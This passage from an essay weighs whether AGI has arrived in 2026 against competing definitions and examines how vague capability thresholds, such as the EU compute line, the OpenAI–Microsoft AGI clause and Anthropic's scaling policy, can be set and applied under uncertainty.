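The results that did exist were uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores show that Astra was still failing many tasks in some of the areas tested. Because the percentages aren't on a common scale, they can't show by themselves that it was better at mathematics than at using a computer.

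ARC-AGI-3 gave the best evidence for Brockman's view, because it tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar. Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. Yet ARC Prize warned against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI. A system that beats every game on the test may still be unable to do other things.

The AGI Society also questioned which system people were judging. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a different, more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. Adding up what several systems can do doesn't show whether any one of them has crossed the threshold.

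In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one contributor takes this worry much further and doubts that there is any single "it" to be intelligent. He sees no natural reason to draw the line between one model and the next, or between two conversations with the same model. That seems too strong, because we can test a named model with a named harness and get results that other people can repeat, which is enough for most purposes. But a claim about "AI" in general can't be tested this way.

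Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about AI, answered Huang with a test that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. It consists of ten very different tasks, and they had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The test has an advantage over most of the public argument because they wrote it before Astra existed and so could not have designed it to include or exclude Astra.

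### The Riemann hypothesis

The next claims followed an announcement on 20 November 2026 by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from the negative even integers, every number at which the zeta function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The function is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed.

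The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. It is far too long for any person to check, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

A computer-checked proof could mislead people if it proved something slightly different from the real hypothesis, or if the checking program had a bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof a day later. They used several independent checkers, some written in other programming languages, so a bug in one was unlikely to appear in the rest.

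unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's statement matched the one already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks and found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family called Dirichlet L-functions.

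So the proof is almost certainly correct, but how mathematicians will judge it is less certain. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. In December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understood the proof.

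It is also hard to divide the credit. Alpöge, a very good mathematician, says that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Claude did much more than a calculator would, but it was following a direction he had chosen.

### What one very high peak shows

On 22 November, Elon Musk wrote that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" (Mint, *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*). He was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, but El Cronista notes that he didn't say which model he meant or give specific evidence.

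Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, calls the proof the greatest intellectual feat ever accomplished (Hindustan Times, *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*). He argues that if AI can do that, it must have enough raw intelligence for almost every other field and lacks only the specialised knowledge and practical know-how.

This assumes that difficulty is a single scale, so a machine that can do the hardest thing can do everything below it. People once thought much the same about chess. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out that chess and integral calculus turned out to be easy even for old-fashioned AI, while manual labour remained hard for the most advanced systems.

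We make Wang's inference about people because it usually works. Someone who proves a great theorem can almost certainly also read a contract, follow a film and make a sandwich. With a machine, the strength of the inference depends on how likely a narrow system would be to produce the same result. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is broadly capable, and that a broadly capable system would have a 50% chance of finding the proof. If a system good only at mathematics would have had a 40% chance, the proof should raise her estimate only from 20% to 24%. If the narrow system would have had only a 5% chance, her estimate should rise to 71%.

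There is good reason to think a narrow system could do well at mathematics. The proof checker Lean can verify each step, so the system can try an enormous number of ideas and discard the bad ones. No program can check in the same way whether the system has given a grieving friend good advice or picked the right builder.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses Susan Schneider's category of "savant" AI, which far exceeds people in some areas and falls far below them in others. According to the paper, Schneider uses it to criticise the assumption that AI must go from narrow to human-level ability before reaching superintelligence. A savant could surpass people in mathematics without ever matching them in other areas.

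Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued from what AI still can't do. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he said that we still lack cars that can drive themselves anywhere and that robots can't come close to what an eight-year-old does with no prior training. He implied that they fall short of cats too. People replied that a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours has already had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars were already carrying paying passengers.

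Those are fair answers about driving, but they don't address the robots or the cats. LeCun also treated two complaints as one, that machines can't do certain things and that they need far too much data to learn them. A car that drives better than people after billions of hours of practice resolves only the first complaint.

Philosophers usually define superintelligence as exceeding people in virtually all domains, and by that definition LeCun's examples are enough to show that it hasn't arrived. They show much less about AGI, since several definitions of it leave out physical tasks. The peak in these systems' performance also makes it very hard to maintain that they can only repeat what they have read.

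### Disagreement, moving standards and small differences

Three arguments come up again and again in this debate, and none of them works as it stands.

Continued disagreement about whether AGI has arrived doesn't settle the question. People disagree about borderline cases, and also about clear ones when they mean different things by a word. Some people say that if AGI had arrived, we wouldn't still be arguing about it, but the same reasoning would prove that it has arrived, because we are also still arguing about whether it hasn't.

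This argument is stronger for definitions that imply visible effects. If machines outperformed people at most economically valuable work, we would expect to see it in what employers buy and whom they hire. Todd worries that saying AGI is already here makes it sound unimpressive, since people will ask why the world isn't stranger. Disagreement over whether any system meets OpenAI's definition is therefore some evidence that none clearly does, although companies may take years to use what they could already buy.

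The second argument, from the other side, is that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it, a complaint made in the title of Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. This does happen. People who once said that passing the Turing test would be enough and now say it isn't should explain why they changed their mind.

Sometimes there is a good reason to change a test after a system passes it. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by using superficial conversational tricks and exploiting the judges' gullibility. People who concluded from this that the test was too easy had found a fault in it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves say that a test that isn't good enough should be amended.

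An apparent change in the standard may also come from different critics setting different tests. If one critic asked for chess in 1980 and another asks for driving in 2026, neither has changed their standard. Enthusiasts have been accused of changing the standard too: Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that enthusiasts later weakened it to good scores on benchmarks.

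A machine doesn't become intelligent because its critics keep raising the standard for intelligence. Someone who keeps raising the height at which he will call a man tall is being unreasonable, but that doesn't make the man any taller. The sensible response is to use definitions that people wrote down before they saw the results.

The third argument is that each model is only slightly better than the last, so if GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't AGI, Astra can't be either. This is the argument of the heap again, and it would rule out AGI however capable models became. The same reasoning run backwards would imply that if Astra is AGI, so was every earlier model, including a program that could barely finish a sentence.

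Even where two models differ that little, it follows only that we shouldn't expect everyone to agree on which was first.

### The definitions against the evidence

The table compares the main definitions with the evidence available by early December 2026. "Borderline" means the evidence is mixed or the definition is too vague to give a clear answer.

| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
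| Passing for human in conversation (Turing test) | Met | Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. |
| Competence at most tasks that a user can describe (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | The case was arguable in 2023, and the models have improved greatly since. |
| DeepMind's "Emerging AGI" | Met | Todd reports that DeepMind's own researchers placed current AI at this level. |
| The breadth and depth of an individual person (Chen and colleagues) | Borderline | The models reach the first two tiers, but critics dispute whether that is enough without independent goals. |
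| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Borderline | AI beats most skilled adults at mathematics, but in early 2026 it did worse than almost anyone at long projects. |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | Borderline | Astra learned new games in few moves, but only after training on a huge amount of data, and there is no pass mark. |
| Ten equally weighted domains (Hendrycks and co-authors) | Not met | GPT-5 scored 57% out of 100%, and Todd doubted that GPT-5.4 would reach 100%. |
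| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not met | For many jobs, employers would still rather have a person. |
| Legg's "minimal AGI" | Untested | It requires months of searching for weak points, and Legg himself still expects it in the future. |
| Every human cognitive capability (Hassabis) | Not met | His list includes the physical skill of elite athletes, and robots can't match a child. |
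| Superintelligence in virtually all domains | Not met | AI is far ahead in some areas and behind in others. |

Some of these verdicts could change quickly. The evidence on long projects dates from early 2026, and a thorough test of a newer model might shift the verdict on "Competent AGI" in either direction. The verdict on OpenAI's definition depends on how people count the work.

A few judgements are true under every serious definition of AGI. A chess program isn't an AGI, however well it plays. The best systems of 2026 aren't narrow in the way a chess program is, and they are much closer to general intelligence than anything from 2020. None of them is superintelligent in every domain. But whether they are AGI depends on the definition, because they clearly meet some definitions and clearly fail others.

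## How should a line be set when the boundary is vague?

Perhaps nothing important should depend on whether AI has crossed a threshold if the answer changes with the definition. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took this position in 2025, when some commentators were calling OpenAI's o3 model an AGI. They argued that AGI is not a milestone because building one would not abruptly change the properties of AI systems or their effects on the world.

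They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and its effects were immediate. They expect AGI to be different on both counts. A new technology brings benefits only after firms have built products around it, trained their staff and reorganised their work, which took decades with electricity and computers. A country that built AGI first wouldn't stay ahead for long, because the know-how spreads quickly.

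Narayanan and Kapoor also separate *capability*, which is what a system can do, from *power*, which depends on what people let it do. A system that could run a laboratory has no power over one until somebody puts it in charge. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

This is a good argument against waiting for an announcement, but a weaker one against thresholds in general. Slow adoption delays effects that need the cooperation of thousands of firms, but some harms need only one user. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the point at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make chemical or biological weapons. If AI research can become self-sustaining, the point at which it does is also a natural threshold. Narayanan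 and Kapoor accept that this might cause some abrupt changes and want early warning of it, though they rightly add that definitions of AGI don't capture it.

Many decisions have only two outcomes, even where there is no natural threshold. A company either releases a model or holds it back. If ability comes in degrees, somebody has to choose a cut-off, although no point on the scale is special.

### The self-torturer

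In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) showed how badly things can go without a line. He imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000. Each week the man may leave the dial alone or turn it up by one and get $10,000. He may never turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him but distant ones don't, which he knows because he can try them all at the start of each week.

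He prefers each setting to the one before it, because each step brings $10,000 and adds no pain that he can notice. But after 1,000 steps, which take a little over 19 years, he prefers the first setting to the last and would give back all $10 million to switch the device off.

This resembles the argument of the heap, but it involves choices rather than statements. Someone on a forced march along a row of men can refuse to answer, but the self-torturer cannot avoid choosing, because leaving the dial alone is also a choice.

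At least one step seems to be a bad bargain. If avoiding the pain at 1,000 is worth more than $10 million to him, the average step adds more than $10,000 worth of pain. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy explained how a step could make his pain worse without his feeling the difference. Suppose he describes his pain many times at each setting. He might call it "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% at the next, so he should expect slightly more pain at the higher one.

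Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that the puzzle survives even when all the steps are exactly alike. Their example is smoking, assuming that each cigarette carries its own small risk of causing a fatal cancer. If that risk is 1 in 100,000, someone who smokes twenty a day for 27 years has about an 86% chance of getting one. Yet every cigarette offers the same trade-off, so there is no particular cigarette at which it becomes a bad one. Under the standard theory of rational choice, it seems that a smoker whose tastes don't change should therefore smoke either every cigarette or none. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it can also be rational to smoke a few and then stop.

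Their own answer starts from what they call *vague projects*, such as writing a good book. An author has to spend many hours writing, but no particular hour is necessary. If she stops to read one more newspaper article, she will still finish the book, but if she reasons this way every time, she won't. So she may be irrational over the year without having made an irrational choice at any moment.

They contrast this with buying milk on a walk home that passes seven shops. Somebody who has passed six must stop at the seventh, because the project is definite and creates a last chance. A vague project has no such last chance. Somebody pursuing one must do enough towards it, and may work on it even when she would rather do something else. The self-torturer has the vague project of living without much pain, so he must stop somewhere, and he may stop at any reasonable setting even though the next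 one looks better.

Critics doubt that vagueness causes the problem. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that our interest in avoiding pain is graded. Less pain is always better, and the self-torturer is not trying to reach some vague level of comfort. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that if vague projects only produce more instances of the heap paradox, they give us no reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

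White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds the permission too generous. If a nuclear plant near an author's office starts to leak, she could leave and finish her article at home with plenty of time before the deadline. She must still write often enough, but this doesn't make it reasonable to stay at her desk. Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that the permission has limits, but White objects that they don't explain where those limits are, so the self-torturer can't tell when the permission applies to him.

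### Choosing a stopping point in advance

The self-torturer could choose a stopping point before he starts, using a method White borrows from the philosopher Erik Carlson. Neighbouring settings are too close to compare usefully, so he should compare settings that are far apart, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. Suppose he prefers 300 to every earlier setting in this series, money included, but 350 is clearly worse than one of them. He should then plan to stop at 300, with $3 million. Stopping at 290 or 310 would have served him nearly as well.

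The plan helps because, at 300, the man now asks whether the place he is heading for is better than the places he could have stopped at, as well as whether one more step is worth $10,000. White thinks this comparison matters more than the promise, because a man who drifts to 1,000 without ever making a plan hasn't broken any resolution but has still gone badly wrong. White therefore proposes that the man may take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the outset, whether or not he made one.

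Philosophers disagree about how firmly an actual plan binds the person who made it. Suppose a woman plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26. Tenenbaum and Raffman can't see what is irrational about this, because 26 is also a good place to stop and, in their version of the story, she is $100,000 richer. Michael Bratman would tell her to keep to 25, because if she abandons her plan, she will probably keep going to the end and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that a rational person has no reason to expect that of herself.

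The disagreement seems to depend on her reason for going on. If it is only that one more step makes no noticeable difference, the same reason will apply at 26 and at every setting after that. But a new fact can justify moving her stopping point once. If a doctor discovers a drug that halves the pain, she can sensibly move it to wherever she would have put it if she had known about the drug. White reports that Quinn held a similar view, that a reasonable plan still binds if it correctly anticipated all the facts.

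### Four kinds of line

People who regulate AI, or do business with it, have tried several ways of drawing a line.

| Device | What it measures | Who decides | How it fails near the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical proxy (EU AI Act) | Computation used in training | Legislators set the number, and regulators can adjust it | Equally able models fall on different sides |
| Contractual trigger (OpenAI and Microsoft) | Whether AGI exists | First OpenAI, later an expert panel | Each side gains from a different answer |
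| Precautionary level (OpenAI's "Critical") | Dangerous ability | The developer | The developer judges its own model, often on unclear evidence |
| Graded scale | Estimated risk, in steps | Whoever sets the steps | Small increases add up unnoticed |

The European Union's AI Act sets its line for general-purpose models at 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations such as additions and multiplications) used in training. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that total in under twelve days. If a model's training exceeds the line, regulators presume that the model has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model that falls below the line in the same category, and can change the number.

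The advantage of this line is that a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. The disadvantage is that computation is only a proxy for the capabilities people worry about. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues used, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched a year later with about 7 × 10²⁴, which would fall below the line. A developer can also stop training just short of the limit. Test scores have a similar weakness as a proxy. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that researchers chase high benchmark scores for money and reputation, although the scores are a poor guide to how a model performs in real use.

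OpenAI and Microsoft's original agreement used AGI itself as the threshold. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason never to accept that it had arrived. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which AGI meant a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to verify than intelligence, but a company could earn that much from a mediocre product if it had no competitors, or earn nothing from a brilliant one by giving it away.

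In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. The panel would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but its members would still have needed a definition of AGI. They never had to find one, because the companies' revised deal of April 2026 dropped the AGI clause, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total.

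Apparently the companies needed to know when their obligations would end, and a date settles that more clearly than a disputed word. The change also made using the word less consequential. When reporters asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler).

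A developer can apply a line before it is sure that a model has crossed it, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking abilities. "Critical" is the highest level of danger in OpenAI's safety framework. In the 2025 version, a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. "Many" and "well-defended" are both vague. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the level and made the designation formal.

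A graded scale avoids a single decisive cutoff. Suppose full safeguards cost $100 million and a model's risk score runs from 0 to 100. With a single line, a one-point error in the score can change a company's spending by the full $100 million. With ten equal steps, the same error can change it by at most $10 million, and with a smooth scale by only $1 million. Anthropic has said it will propose a "regulatory ladder" for governments, with policies that get stricter as risk increases.

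But some decisions can't be divided this way. A company either publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download or it doesn't, and it can't withdraw them afterwards. A scale with very small steps also recreates the self-torturer's situation. If each new model is only slightly riskier than the last and needs only slightly better safeguards, nobody may ever compare the current risk with the one they accepted at the start. A scale therefore still needs a point, fixed in advance, at which people stop and make that comparison.

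### Models near Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with the lighter set of safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A margin like this is still vague, because people can argue about how far is far enough, but a mistake does less damage because the disputed cases are further from the threshold.

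On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but warned that a crossing was hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, when it published a complete rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that levels set in advance were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Biology was its main example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave an ambiguous result, and such trials are so slow that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

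When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards. It found that this worked for its own models but did not persuade others, since uncertainty is a weak argument for asking a whole industry to act.

The July 2026 version relies less on fixed levels. For each threshold, it recommends requiring a developer to make a strong argument that its models are safe. This shifts the burden of proof, so doubt counts against release. But Anthropic acknowledges that people can disagree about what makes an argument strong, and would prefer independent bodies to judge.

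One of the remaining thresholds uses exact numbers. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast for reasons that plausibly include automation. "Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one. If the effective computation behind a model grows 9-fold in a normal year, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a doubled year.

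Even when the threshold is exactly 2, it can be unclear whether it has been crossed. METR's estimate for Anthropic was just under 2, with a confidence interval wide enough that the true value could be on either side. Anthropic's rule is also harder to meet because it compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace of earlier years. But the rule applies even if Anthropic only expects a doubling, so the company doesn't have to wait for proof.

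The rewrite also weakened the policy. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't promise to follow the recommendations alone. By the test for the woman at setting 25, some of its reasons are good. It learned that its thresholds were hard to measure and that governments had not provided the help it hoped for. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also judges that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow.

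The argument from competition is more worrying. Anthropic reasons that if it paused while less careful companies continued, the world could become less safe. That may be true, but it will be equally true at every later threshold, for every company in the race. Like the thought that one more step makes no difference, the argument can therefore be used to justify continuing indefinitely.

### The cost of each mistake

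A decision-maker who doesn't know whether a model has crossed a threshold can still decide what to do if she can compare the two mistakes she might make. Let q be the probability that the model has crossed it. Let C be the loss from acting needlessly, for example by delaying a harmless model, and L the loss from failing to act when the model is dangerous.

If she acts, she makes a mistake with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q)C. If she doesn't, the expected cost is qL. Acting is better when qL is greater than (1 − q)C, which means when

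q > C/(C + L).

With C = 1 and L = 9, this comes to 0.1. She should act if there is more than a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, even if it probably hasn't.

| Probability q | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 3.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 8.10 |

The third row roughly fits Anthropic's acceleration. Someone who treats METR's interval as a measure of her own uncertainty would see about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. She should apply the safeguards if L is 9 times C, and wait if the two are equal. She can make this choice without settling whether the company has crossed its line.

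The rule also helps interpret "cannot rule out". Taken literally, the phrase would require action in every case, since nobody can rule out anything with certainty. In practice it must mean that the probability is above some small figure. If failing to act is 99 times as bad as acting needlessly, that figure is 1%. A company that uses the phrase should say roughly what probability it has in mind, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether it is being cautious.

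When q is near 0.1, the choice hardly matters because both options have almost the same expected cost. Arguing about whether q is 0.09 or 0.11 is therefore a waste of time, unless the real disagreement is about C and L, which are often harder to settle. A company bears most of C through lost sales, while much of L falls on other people, so if left to itself it may set its line too high.

### Can a probability express vagueness?

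So far q has represented ignorance. On the epistemic account of borderline cases, vagueness is also a kind of ignorance, so q could cover both. On the semantic accounts, there may be no hidden fact about which side of the line a borderline model is on, so it is less clear what q would mean.

Two models could both get a q of 0.5 for the ability to design a dangerous weapon. Nobody has tested the first, which can do either the whole job or none of it. Testers know everything about the second, which can reliably do half of the steps and is a borderline case of "able to design a weapon".

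For the first model, with the same costs as before, acting at once has an expected cost of 0.5. A perfect test would reduce this to zero, because the company would act only if the model was dangerous, so the test is worth up to 0.5. Another test of the second model is worth nothing, because there is nothing left to find out. Multiplying the full loss of 9 by 0.5 also makes no sense for this model, because the harm depends on what people can do with half of the steps. If the other half is easy, the expected loss may be close to 9, and if it is nearly impossible, the loss may be close to zero. The harm is the same whether or not we call the model "able".

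So q should usually describe uncertainty about facts, such as what a model can do and who might use it. The decision-maker can estimate the harm for each possibility directly, without first deciding which word applies. The rule with a single L is therefore a simplification, which works well if harm rises abruptly at a natural threshold. If harm rises smoothly, a model just past the line is hardly more dangerous than one just short of it, and she should put the line roughly where the expected harm begins to exceed the cost of the safeguards.

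A vague word does need a probability in one situation. If a contract or law attaches consequences to "AGI", a company may have to guess how a panel or court will apply the term. The members of OpenAI's panel might have known every fact about a model and still disagreed about whether it was AGI. But their vote would have been an ordinary uncertain event, and Microsoft could have given a q of 0.5 to their deciding that the model was AGI without believing that it was half an AGI.
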